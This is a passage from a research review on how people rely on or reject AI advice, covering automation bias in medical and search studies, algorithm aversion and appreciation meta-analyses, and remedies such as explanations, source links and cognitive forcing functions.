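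Even so, more than 40% of people with highlighting chose the wrong car, even though the warning appeared in the right place and asking again usually fixed the problem. Making people think before they see the answer, or adding explanations, raises separate problems.

### When advice helps most people and harms some

In Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 second-year medical students attended a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then ranked possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot, and ranked them again. Accuracy rose overall, most among the students who started out weakest. It improved for 65 students, worsened for 26 and stayed the same for the other 94.

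Students whose answers got worse and students whose answers improved both rated the AI as more influential than students whose accuracy did not change did. Hayden and colleagues infer that students could not reliably tell helpful from harmful influence, which they consider consistent with automation bias. But the exercise had no group that reconsidered the case without a chatbot, and some people would change a right answer to a wrong one just by thinking again. The 26 students also did not necessarily all follow wrong advice, since a student can misunderstand a sound answer or pick the wrong part of it.

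*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested a non-conversational aid and found a similar mix of benefit and harm. In the study, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 microscope images, then did so again at least two weeks later with an AI's estimates on the screen. Performance improved overall, but in about 7% of cases wrong advice overturned an estimate that had been correct. Earlier studies in other medical specialties had reported rates of 6% to 11%.

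The pathologists' 7% and the students' 14% (26 of 185) don't show that the chatbot did twice the damage, because they measure different things. The 7% counts correct judgments that wrong advice reversed, while the 14% counts students whose ranking got worse for any reason. The groups also differ, since the pathologists had years of practice and the students were in their second year.

### Direction, size and conditions

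As with earlier systems, people make errors of commission (following wrong advice) when they use language models. They make more wrong decisions when a model gives them wrong answers, whether researchers planted the errors or the model produced them itself.

The size of the effect is harder to judge because the studies used different tasks and comparisons. Three of them compared people with and without wrong advice.

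| Study | Source of the wrong advice | Error | Rate with wrong advice | Rate in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosier and colleagues | Automated checklist | Shutting down the wrong engine | 75% | 25% with a paper checklist |
| Lyell and colleagues | Prescribing alerts | Withholding a safe medicine | 64% | 7% with no alerts |
| Spatharioti and colleagues | Search tool built on GPT-3.5 | Choosing the wrong car | 53% | 7% with ordinary search |

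The increases are similar, at 50, 57 and 46 percentage points, but each depends on how tempting the researchers made the error and how easily people could discover it. These results give no reason to think that people are much more or much less easily misled by a language model than by an alert.

The control group in the Pakistani trial had sound advice, so the trial has to be compared with a different kind of study. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes the closest older match, an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers gave correct ratings 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong.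 For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%. That 36-point loss is about the same as the estimated loss of 37 points per flawed case in the Pakistani trial. But the radiologists saw a suggestion for every image, whereas the doctors in Pakistan could choose not to look at the advice.

A direct comparison of the size of automation bias would give people the same wrong recommendation, at the same error rate, either as a bare alert or as an assistant's reply. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found no direct test of whether fluent, confident language makes automation bias more likely.

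Less is known about the conditions that make people more likely to follow wrong advice. Experience only partly protected the radiologists. More experienced pathologists depended less on the AI, and time pressure made the pathologists' errors more severe but not more frequent. In the prescribing experiment, neither interruptions nor more complicated cases had a detectable effect. The trial in Pakistan, the search experiments and the student exercise did not vary workload, time pressure or professional experience at random, so they can't show whether these conditions matter in the same way with a language model. They do show that neither a course on AI nor the freedom to ignore it is enough to prevent people from following wrong advice.

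### What an assistant leaves out

*Black Box Warning* (2023), an article on the use of language models in infectious disease consultations, predicted that they would cause errors of omission as well as errors of commission. But the trial in Pakistan and the search experiments tested wrong answers, and the student exercise measured changes in ranking. None of them isolated what people overlook because an assistant failed to mention it, so the verdict for omission errors is "not yet tested".

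Part of the difficulty is knowing what a missing warning means. Prescribing software checks every order, so if no alert appears, that suggests the order is safe. An assistant that only answers questions gives no such assurance about things nobody asked about. But when a doctor asks it to summarise a patient's record, a summary that leaves out a penicillin allergy implies that there is nothing important to add. Similarly, if a lawyer asks for the risks in a contract and the assistant lists four out of five, the list implies that there are no others. Long, orderly answers look complete, so they might make such gaps harder to suspect.

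Some assistants now also give advice without being asked. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested a system that listened to a consultation and made suggestions while the doctor was still gathering information. A doctor who gets used to such prompts may start to take the lack of one as a sign that nothing is wrong, much as the students in the flight simulator did.

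Researchers could adapt the design of the prescribing experiment. Everyone would review the same documents, each containing one serious problem. One group would have no assistant, one would have an assistant's summary that mentions the problem, and one would have the same summary with the problem left out. If the third group missed the problem more often than the first, the omission finding would have carried over. The first group is essential because people also miss many problems when they work alone, as the medical students did when they overlooked about half of the dangerous prescriptions without alerts.

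### Should people check less as models improve?

Newer models make fewer mistakes on most tasks than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o did, so it may be sensible to check them less. Checking takes time, and the person checking may also replace a right answer with a wrong one. If all errors are equally harmful, then on average:

gain from checking = (share of answers that are wrong × share of those that the check corrects × harm of an error) − (share of answers that are right × share of those that the check spoils × harm of an error) − cost of checking

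Suppose each check loses 1 point and each error loses 100, and that checking corrects half of the wrong answers but changes 2% of the right ones to wrong. If a model gets 10% of answers wrong, checking gains an average of 5 points per answer from corrections, but loses 1.8 from new errors and 1 for the check itself, for a net gain of 2.2. If a model gets only 1% wrong, checking gains 0.5 and loses almost 2 from new errors and 1 for the check, for a net loss of about 2.5. A person who stopped checking the more accurate model would be making a good decision, even though they would still follow nearly every wrong answer it gave.

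According to Medical Economics, some doctors go further, arguing in an essay in the medical journal *JAMA* that once AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than the two together. Human supervision could then make care worse.

It can be reasonable to follow a model even against one's own evidence. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 99% of the time and a doctor 80%, with independent errors. The probability that only the model is right is 0.99 × 0.20 = 0.198, and the probability that only the doctor is right is 0.01 × 0.80 = 0.008. When they disagree, a doctor who defers to the model will therefore be right about 96% of the time. Jovchevski and colleagues, however, regard following a machine despite being aware of contrary evidence as an excessive transfer of trust, which also interferes with a professional's duty to exercise judgment. They call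 this strong automation bias, and call it weak when people don't consult the contrary evidence.

This defence doesn't work equally well for the older experiments. Skitka's students knew that their gauges were completely reliable and that the aid was not. Sensible trust might excuse a student who skipped the gauges to save effort, but not one who read them and followed the false prompt anyway. The crowd workers choosing SUVs had a better excuse for not checking, because they received the same payment even if they chose wrongly.

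The best reply to the case for checking less is that an average error rate can hide a small group of questions that the model often gets wrong. Suppose 2% of questions are awkward for a model, and it gets 40% of those wrong but only 0.2% of the rest. Its overall error rate is then about 1%. Under the assumptions above, checking every answer loses 2.5 units per question, while checking only the awkward ones gains almost 18 units per question checked. In that case people should check only the awkward questions, but a question's difficulty for a person is a poor guide to which ones those are. Bengio and colleagues noted in February 2026 that leading systems could answer expert science questions but still had trouble counting the objects in an image. The users of the plain-text search tool had no other guide, and they followed up on wrong answers no more often than on right ones.

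Relying on a person to catch the remaining errors is not safe either. AHRQ, the US government agency that researches health care quality, cautions that people are not always effective or consistent reviewers of AI output. This supports the *JAMA* essay's doubts about supervision, but it is also a reason not to count a doctor's signature as a safeguard when deciding whether a model is reliable enough to use.

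Greater accuracy may also make people less able to deal with the errors that remain. Romeo and Conti point out that higher accuracy can strengthen trust and so make automation bias more likely. If a model's error rate fell from 10% to 1% while the share of wrong answers that people follow rose from 50% to 90%, followed errors would drop from 5 per 100 answers to 0.9. An experiment that measured only how often people accept wrong answers would show that over-reliance had nearly doubled, although bad decisions had fallen by more than four fifths. Total harm would rise only if people also began using the model for decisions in which an error did more than five times as much damage.

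## Do people still mark advice down because a machine gave it?

Algorithm aversion is rejecting good advice because it came from a machine, the opposite error to following wrong advice. If it carries over to language models, even an assistant that gives better advice than the people around it will help less than it could. Most of what researchers believe about algorithm aversion goes back to two papers, one from 2015 and one from 2019. The papers measured different things, though later writers often present them as contradicting each other.

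### Losing confidence after seeing mistakes

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to bet on either a statistical model or a human forecaster. In the first of their five studies, 361 people in a university laboratory played admissions officers and predicted how successful real business school students had been. Before betting, one group made 15 forecasts and learned the right answers. A second group saw the model's forecasts and the right answers, a third saw both sets of forecasts, and a fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their pay would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students.

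Choosing the model would have earned people $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for relying on their own forecasts. But people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't. Seeing their own mistakes did not significantly put people off their own forecasts. The result was similar when people chose between the model and another participant's forecasts. It also held in two online studies with 1,446 people who ranked US states by number of airline passengers, even though the human forecasts there had nearly twice the model's average error.

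Of the people who saw both forecasters at work, 83% saw the model do better. Even they were less likely to choose it than people who had never seen it perform, although in one study this difference could have been due to chance. The size of the effect varied a lot. The test statistics imply that the correlation between having seen both forecasters and rejecting the model was 0.38 in the first study but only 0.15 in the largest.

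Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 among people with no experience of the model's forecasting or their own, and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. The corresponding drop in people's confidence in themselves, from 2.70 to 2.47, was not significant.

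On another of their measures, the loss of confidence looks more even between the model and people's own forecasts. In the largest study, people with no experience expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, and people who had seen it perform expected 15. For their own forecasts, the expected number fell from 17 to 8. Both expectations roughly halved but were still far too high, since the true figures were about 6 for the model and 2 for people. People may have lost more confidence in the model partly because they had expected more of it to begin with. If so, how people react to an assistant's mistakes should depend on how good they thought it was beforehand.

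### More weight for an algorithm's advice

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) tested how people respond to an algorithm's advice before they know how well it performs. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice of 163 pounds (the true weight was 164) and guessed again. Logg and colleagues told some participants that the advice came from an algorithm and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged those guesses.

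The average weight of advice was 0.45 with the algorithm label and 0.30 with the human one (d = 0.42). The gap was similar when people predicted the chart positions of songs (0.37 and 0.21) and how attractive one stranger would find another (0.38 and 0.26). Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and on average they expected people to give more weight to the human advice.

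The preference for the algorithm was weaker when the alternative was the person's own judgment. In the airline task, which Logg and colleagues borrowed from the 2015 paper, 88% of people chose the algorithm over another participant, but only 66% chose it over their own judgment. The preference also depended on expertise. Seventy national security professionals gave little weight to advice from either the algorithm or people, and their forecasts were less accurate than those of lay people who had received the algorithm's advice.

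### Why the two results are compatible

Logg and colleagues point out that people in the 2015 experiments who had not seen any forecasts either preferred the model or were roughly indifferent, which is consistent with their own results. A person can start out favouring an algorithm and abandon it after it makes mistakes. Logg and colleagues object that other researchers cite the 2015 paper as evidence of a general dislike of algorithms, when it is about the effect of seeing one make mistakes. Both the initial preference and the loss of confidence after errors therefore need retesting with language models.

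How people are allowed to use the advice also matters. Participants in the first 2015 study had to accept all ten of the model's forecasts or none, whereas people can compromise in studies that measure the weight of advice. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025), 280 people predicted hourly bicycle rentals with help from a statistical model whose average error was 80 bicycles. They were more willing to use the model if they could adjust each prediction by up to 50, which replicated a 2018 result by Dietvorst and colleagues. Showing people how the model worked had no significant effect. Users can edit an assistant's answer or keep only part of it, and this alone may make aversion weaker with assistants.

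The loss of confidence may also be partly temporary. Chacon, Kausel and Reyes studied advice-taking over several days in *A longitudinal approach for understanding algorithm use*. People used advice from an inaccurate algorithm less than advice from an equally inaccurate person, but the gap was largest at the start and then shrank. A 20-minute experiment would measure the gap near its largest.

### Two large meta-analyses

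In *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), one of two analyses that pooled this literature that year, Qin and colleagues combined 442 effects from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They proposed that people prefer AI only if they see it as more capable than humans and see no need for personal treatment. People favoured AI where both conditions held (d = 0.27, 95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.37) and favoured humans where either was missing (d = −0.50, interval −0.63 to −0.37). MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) gives fraud detection as an example of a task where people favour AI, and therapy and job interviews as examples where they favour humans.

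The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* breaks the results down further. The average effects below exclude eight outliers, and positive numbers mean that people preferred AI.

| | Personal treatment seen as unnecessary | Personal treatment seen as necessary |
|---|---|---|
| AI seen as more capable | 0.27 | −0.43 |
| AI not seen as more capable | −0.47 | −0.36 |

Failing one condition was about as bad as failing both. Going by these averages, a better model would win people over on impersonal tasks but make little difference on personal ones, unless people also came to believe it could treat them as individuals. An assistant that remembers its user might change that belief. However, the table compares different studies, and nobody randomly assigned tasks to its cells.

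The averages also don't predict well what any single new study will find. Even for tasks that met both conditions, Qin and colleagues estimated that 80% of new studies would have effects between −0.14 and 0.67, so some would still find mild aversion. All the papers they included date from 2000 to 2022, and ChatGPT came out at the end of that period, so the review describes reactions to earlier decision aids and robots.

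Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, analysed 440 effects from 76,142 participants in two decades of consumer research. They found a small average aversion to AI (d = −0.21). It was weaker in more realistic studies, and it approached zero in the most recent years, particularly for judgments of competence and performance.

The two reviews seem to disagree about robots. Zehnle and colleagues found the most negative responses to robots and other AI with a physical form, while Qin and colleagues found stronger appreciation for robots than for algorithms without a body. The robot studies in each review may have differed in other ways, such as the task. An overall average is more reliable than a comparison between subgroups.

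### What a shrinking average can show

The trend that Zehnle and colleagues found is good evidence that aversion is lower in recent experiments than in older ones. But the machines, participants, tasks and methods all changed over the same period, so the trend doesn't establish that people have got used to AI.

The average d can rise even if d for each kind of task stays the same. Suppose, using the results of Qin and colleagues, that d is always 0.27 for tasks that meet both conditions and −0.50 for the rest. The average is about −0.21 if 38% of the tasks in a year's studies meet both conditions, and zero if 65% do. That share might have grown because researchers moved from robot surgeons to spreadsheets, in which case the trend reflects only their choice of topics. Or it might have grown because AI improved so much that people now see it as more capable on tasks where they used to prefer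 a human. Acceptance would then really have risen, even though people still judged machines by the same two standards.

Some of the decline in aversion over time may also come from changes in method, if recent studies are more realistic and realistic studies find smaller effects. Journals may have become more willing to publish results that show no aversion. Analysts can adjust for recorded differences between studies, but they may not be able to separate the effects of two features that changed in the same years. The wording has changed too, so an experiment that offered advice from "a computer program" in 2005 didn't test reactions to the same thing as one that offered advice from "AI" in 2025.

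The source of advice could still matter even if the average effect is near zero, because strong appreciation on some tasks and strong aversion on others would cancel out. Zehnle and colleagues maintain a public repository where other researchers can add new effects, which will make the estimate of the trend more precise. But to attribute the trend to a change in people, researchers would need to repeat the same experiment over several years, with the same materials and comparable participants.

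### The text and the label

Language models complicate the question because their advice often differs from a person's in quality. Howe, Fay and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists*, showed 404 people a question from an advice column with the columnist's reply and ChatGPT's. People found ChatGPT's reply more balanced, complete and empathetic. The two replies had different wording, so the study doesn't show whether people would have judged the same reply differently under another name.

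In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), expert raters preferred replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5 to top Reddit comments, even though they often suspected that the models' replies came from AI. That counts against a strong aversion to AI advice, but raters also flagged about one in five human comments as AI, so suspecting that a reply came from AI is not the same as being told it did.

*Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) measured the effect of the label separately from the effect of the text. Participants rated advice written by people and by a language model. The experimenters told 255 of them that it came from AI and 245 that it came from humans. The average quality rating was 3.60 with the AI label and 3.91 with the human one (d = −0.26), so people did mark advice down for coming from AI, by about as much as the average in the older consumer research. Regardless of label,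 the model's texts averaged 4.05 and the human texts 3.46 (d = 0.53). If the two effects simply add up, the model's advice would still score about 0.28 points higher than human advice when both are labelled honestly.

*Me vs. the machine?* also found that people rated advice lower when they knew it came from ChatGPT. All participants saw the same ChatGPT advice, but those who knew its source rated it less effective, lower in quality and less authentic than those who thought another online worker had written it. They were also less inclined to recommend following it.

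Other experiments found no penalty for advice labelled as coming from AI. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, told people that answers to economics questions came from either human economists or AI chatbots, and asked them to judge whether the answers were correct. People did not systematically favour the answers attributed to economists. In *Trusting the AI rather than the expert?*, people who made judgments about the 2024 Olympic Games were slightly more confident when the information they received was labelled as coming from AI rather than from an expert.

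The penalties appeared with personal or empathetic advice and not with economics or sport, which fits the idea that people mind AI more when they want personal treatment. But the experiments also differed in their participants and measures, and one doesn't fit this idea. In *People devalue generative AI's competence but not its advice*, which covered both personal and societal problems, people rated AI advisors as less competent than human ones but rated their advice no lower, and were just as willing to act on it or share it.

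### Aversion to AI or favouritism toward humans?

Suppose people rate a text 7 out of 10 when it has a human label and 6 when it has an AI label. The AI label could be lowering the rating, or the human label could be raising it. An experiment needs a version with no label to tell which. If that version gets a 7, the AI label lowers the rating, and if it gets a 6, the human label raises it. This matters to a company deciding whether to disclose its use of AI, because leaving out the label would raise ratings only if the AI label lowers them.

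Researchers disagree about whether the bias more often comes from favouring humans or from marking down AI. Zhang and Gosline (2023), in *Human favoritism, not AI aversion*, studied persuasive content from people, ChatGPT-4 and combinations of the two, and interpret the bias as favouritism toward humans. *People devalue generative AI's competence but not its advice* reports that the gap in competence ratings comes mainly from lower ratings of AI.

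*Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) describes a design in which participants saw financial advice from AI, experts and online communities with correct source labels, wrong labels or no labels. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) used the same three conditions. Correct labels did not significantly change the gap between expert and AI advice on any of ten ratings, including overall quality and intended reliance. Wrong labels significantly changed the gap on one rating, how well the advice fitted the situation, but with so many comparisons that result could easily be due to chance.

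Antoniou asks whether people mark AI down because they believe it is less able or because they dislike using it. In her model, someone judging an answer combines a prior belief about the source with the evidence in the answer, weighting each by its precision, just as a person can weight their own estimate against advice.

Someone might expect a quality of 70 from economists and 60 from chatbots, then read an answer that looks like an 80. If their prior expectation and the evidence are equally precise, they will rate the answer 75 if it came from an economist and 70 if it came from a chatbot. If the evidence is nine times as precise, the ratings are 79 and 78, so the gap nearly disappears. A dislike of chatbots, by contrast, raises the quality an answer needs before the person will accept it, and clearer evidence doesn't lower that threshold.

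An aversion based on beliefs should therefore fade as people find it easier to judge AI's answers, while one based on dislike could persist even if the models improve. Antoniou's experiment found no aversion, so it could not distinguish between these causes. In *People devalue generative AI's competence but not its advice*, good experiences with AI advice made people more willing to choose AI as an advisor. This suggests that beliefs play some part, although good experiences might also reduce dislike.

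### Has anyone repeated the 2015 experiment?

No one seems to have directly retested the 2015 result with a language model. A retest would have to compare how people react to the same mistakes from a model and from a person.

The closest experiment is in Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written prompt. One, three or five attempts failed, depending on the group. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, which would earn them 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. A computer picked a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, participants do best by bidding what the chance is worth to them, so someone who expects the tool to succeed 80% of the time should bid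 40 cents.

The average bid was 27 cents after participants saw one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. They relied less on the tool after seeing more errors, but this isn't necessarily aversion, because a tool that fails more often is worth less. If participants had expected the success rates they had just seen, they would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. Their bids fell by 6 cents instead of 20, so they seem to have underreacted to the extra errors.

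Participants had to write their own prompts and may have doubted their ability to do so. If they expected to succeed only 60% as often as in the demonstrations, a bid of 27 cents after one error would be right. But the bids should then have fallen by 12 cents, still twice the actual drop. Anthis and colleagues also expected errors on easy diagrams to put people off more than errors on hard ones, but found no significant difference.

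Participants in this experiment never saw a person make the same mistakes. Neither did those in the comparison by McGrath and colleagues, who found that an error lowered trust in ChatGPT's text and Google's snippets by similar amounts. The claim that people forgive humans more readily than machines has therefore not yet been tested for language models.

A retest could show everyone the same answers, including the same mistakes, but tell some people they came from an assistant and others that they came from a human advisor. Other groups would choose which to rely on without seeing any answers first. But the 2015 experiment depended on people with no experience of the model, and many people have now seen ChatGPT make mistakes. Giving the assistant a new name wouldn't remove that experience. Researchers would at least have to measure how much participants had used assistants and check whether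 the result differed for people who had hardly used one.

Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, adapted the 2015 design by replacing the human participants with language models. When asked to rate their trust on a scale of 1 to 100, all eight models gave human experts higher average ratings than algorithms, by between 5 and 31 points. They were then shown ten predictions from an expert and ten from an algorithm, and told to bet on one of the two. The models favoured the algorithm overall, even though each source was more accurate in half of the trials.

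This is useful for deciding whether to let a model choose between a doctor's opinion and a diagnostic program. It is not evidence about people, even though the models' trust ratings mostly went in the same direction as those of human participants in an earlier study. A researcher who had used the models in place of people in the betting task would have found a preference for algorithms, whereas the 2015 experiments found that people turned away from algorithms after seeing them perform.

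### Disliking AI and using it anyway

Zehnle and colleagues note that consumers use AI daily through tools like ChatGPT, although experiments often find them resistant to it. Both can be true because most of these experiments compare a machine with a person who is equally easy to consult, whereas outside the laboratory the person may be expensive or unavailable. Suppose someone values a doctor's advice at 8 and an AI assistant's at 6, but values the time and money required at 5 for the doctor and 1 for the assistant. The assistant is then the better choice, with a net value of 5 against 3. This person would use the assistant every day and still truthfully say in a survey that they prefer doctors.

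A dislike of AI doesn't predict that people will avoid it, so heavy use doesn't show that aversion has gone. Usage figures also don't measure how much weight people give the advice, since someone may ask an assistant for ideas ten times a day and reject most of them.

People's attitudes to machine advice can be more or less favourable than their behaviour, even within a single experiment. In *People devalue generative AI's competence but not its advice*, people rated AI as less competent but were no less willing to act on its advice, although they chose AI less often when they could pick their advisor. In the 2015 studies, people who had seen the model perform were about equally confident in the model and the human, yet most of them bet on the human. Qin and colleagues found that appreciation was stronger in attitudes than in behaviour, so a survey could overstate how readily people would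 use AI.

Most of the experiments with language models measured ratings or intentions, and there is much less evidence on how far people move toward the advice. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* measured this with 69 participants, who received advice from a company's AI, a personal AI and a human expert. Participants gave the company's AI 0.056 less weight than the expert and the personal AI 0.028 less, but neither difference was significant. The first result is compatible with a range from about 0.14 less weight for the company's AI to 0.03 more. That range excludes the 0.12 to 0.16 advantage Logg and colleagues found for algorithms, but their human advisors were ordinary participants, not experts. *Strategic Advice* also did not isolate the effect of the label. Repeating the photograph experiment could isolate it by giving everyone the same advice of 163 pounds and attributing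 it to ChatGPT, an algorithm or other people.

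## Do the old remedies for over-reliance still work?

Researchers spent years trying to stop people from accepting bad advice from decision aids. Most of their remedies involved explaining the advice, making people think before accepting it, or teaching them about the risks. A remedy that only makes people accept less advice is not much use, because they then reject good advice along with the bad. A fair test therefore has to measure how people respond to both.

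### Explaining the advice

Designers hoped that explanations would expose an AI's faulty reasoning, and early experiments seemed to show that explanations improved people's decisions. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI in those experiments was usually much more accurate than the people. In one experiment on telling genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, people were right 51% of the time on their own and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often would have raised their scores, even if they ignored what the explanation said.

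Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answered questions from a law school admission test. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation, such as highlighting on the words that most influenced the AI. Explanations often made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so overall accuracy changed little. In a pilot study, explanations did less harm when they also highlighted words that pointed to the opposite answer. The researchers then built a version that explained the alternative only when the AI was unsure, but it did not significantly improve accuracy.

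Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that explanations failed to reduce over-reliance in earlier studies because checking them took about as much effort as doing the task. They ran five experiments in which 731 people in total looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations made no difference to over-reliance on easy mazes, but on harder ones, people who saw an explanation over-relied less than people who saw only the answer. Over-reliance also fell when the explanations were easier to follow and when a correct answer paid more.

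Suppose the AI is wrong one time in five, and each mistake is as bad as losing 100 seconds of work. Someone who accepts an answer unchecked then loses the equivalent of 20 seconds on average. Accepting makes sense if solving the maze alone or checking an answer without an explanation takes 60 seconds, but checking makes sense if an explanation cuts the checking time to 10 seconds.

### When every answer comes with reasons

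A person can easily check an explanation of a maze by comparing the suggested path with the walls on the screen. But when a language model explains a factual answer, the explanation usually consists of more factual claims, and a reader who couldn't check the answer often can't check those either. If Vasconcelos and colleagues are right, such explanations should not reduce over-reliance. The experiment with the fictional model Theta fits this prediction, because the explanations raised agreement with wrong answers as well as right ones. The direction of Bansal and colleagues' finding therefore carries over to language models.

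People may also misunderstand what a model's explanation is. Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT, and nine of them took its reasons as an at least partly accurate account of how it had reached its answer. That is a fair way to read highlighting that comes directly from the weights of a simple classifier, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* warns that a language model's reasons are not guaranteed to show how it reached its answer.

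Removing the explanations would cause a different problem, because people who are used to getting reasons may distrust an answer without them even when it is right. Of the 308 people in the experiment with Theta, 28 wrote that they had gone against an answer because it came without an explanation.

### Sources and visible contradictions

Links to sources are closer to the maze explanations, because they give the reader something to compare the answer with. Kim and colleagues added three links to half of Theta's answers. The links led to real, relevant and mostly accurate web pages.

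| What came with the answer | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Showing sources alone raised agreement with right answers and lowered agreement with wrong ones. Adding an explanation undid most of the drop in agreement with wrong answers.

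Whether to show the explanation along with the sources depends on how accurate the model is. Compared with showing sources alone, showing both raises people's accuracy by 6.5 points when the model is right and lowers it by 8.7 when it is wrong, so showing both is better overall if the model is right more than about 57% of the time. If the model were right 95% of the time, people would answer about 77% of questions correctly with both and 71% with sources alone. This assumes that people would treat a very accurate model as they treated Theta, which was wrong half the time. A hospital that worries mainly about rare but disastrous errors might still prefer sources alone.

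Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, while 45 opened at least one every time they could. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link still answered incorrectly most of the time, but they were correct more often than people who had links and ignored them (37% versus 24%). Participants chose whether to click, so reading the sources may not explain the whole difference.

Links can also reassure people who don't read them. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, adding sources raised people's average confidence in their own answers from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7, although more than two thirds of those answers were wrong. Kim and colleagues point out that real systems sometimes cite pages that don't support their claims or don't exist, and such links could make over-reliance worse.

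*Show me the evidence* (Warren, 2026) tested whether explanations change how people use evidence. Participants without fact-checking expertise judged claims with an AI's help and could easily open the underlying evidence. They relied on the evidence in every condition, but looked at it less often when the AI explained its verdict in ordinary prose. They turned to it when an explanation seemed inadequate or flawed. The danger is therefore greatest when a wrong answer comes with a good explanation, because people then have the least reason to check the evidence.

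A contradiction inside the answer is even easier to check than a link. One of Theta's explanations included the claim that skin contains a higher percentage of water than lungs, followed by figures of 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. People agreed with 69.7% of Theta's wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it was consistent. Kim and colleagues did not plant the contradictions, so people may have doubted those answers for other reasons. People still agreed with most of the self-contradictory answers, so making an error easy to find is not enough if they don't look for it.

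### Making people think first

Doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt hasty decisions, which psychologists call cognitive forcing functions. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such functions with a simulated decision aid. They showed 199 online workers pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. The AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the pictures. In the three forcing designs, people either had to click to see the AI's suggestion, made their own choice before seeing it and could then revise, or waited 30 seconds for it. Other participants saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately, or had no AI.

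When the AI was wrong about which ingredient to remove, people followed it 64% of the time with ordinary explanations and 48% with forcing. They picked the right ingredient 8% of the time with ordinary explanations, 27% with forcing and 49% with no AI, so forcing prevented only part of the harm. Forcing did not significantly reduce over-reliance in the full decision, which also included choosing the replacement.

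Forcing did not improve overall results either. Across all the pictures, people picked the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it. With forcing, they caught more of the AI's bad suggestions but made less use of its good ones. The AI was right on three quarters of the pictures, and the averages imply that people's success on those pictures fell from about 72% to 67%.

Buçinca and colleagues also report that people liked the most effective designs least, but the evidence for this trade-off is mixed. People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). However, there was no significant difference in trust or in average willingness to use the system often (3.62 with forcing, 3.78 without). The main support is a correlation in which participants who liked or trusted a system more did worse when it was wrong. That could simply mean that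 trusting people both like a system and accept what it suggests.

Forcing also helped some people more than others. When the advice was wrong, it raised the share of fully correct decisions from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy demanding mental work. Among the others, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance.

### Reflecting on an assistant's plan

Choosing an ingredient takes one decision, but an assistant may propose a six-step plan and then write a long document based on it. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing people to reflect on such plans. The 214 participants reviewed plans and drafts that GPT-4o wrote for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews and summarising a news article. Three of the plans contained a planted error: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps.

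Participants first rated how ready the work was. One group then had to identify an assumption behind at least one step of the plan. A second group chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third did both exercises, and a control group just clicked "Proceed". Everyone then rated the work again and wrote feedback. The researchers counted accepting a flawed plan or draft as over-reliance.

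Over-reliance was lowest in the group that looked for assumptions and highest in the group that imagined a step failing. These two groups differed significantly, but neither differed significantly from the control group, so the experiment does not show that either exercise was better than nothing. Ghosh and colleagues nevertheless say the assumptions exercise reduced over-reliance.

A second analysis, which adjusts for differences between participants and tasks, conflicts with the raw data. It reverses the order of the groups, putting accuracy at 33% for the assumptions group, 52% for the control group and 58% for the group that imagined a failure. It also shows people doing better on the tasks with errors, whereas in the raw data they did worse. The analysis may have coded correct and incorrect responses the wrong way round, but the paper does not explain the conflict.

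Participants were again poor judges of what worked. They rated the two exercises together as more helpful than either alone, but the combination did not significantly reduce over-reliance.

### An assistant that asks questions

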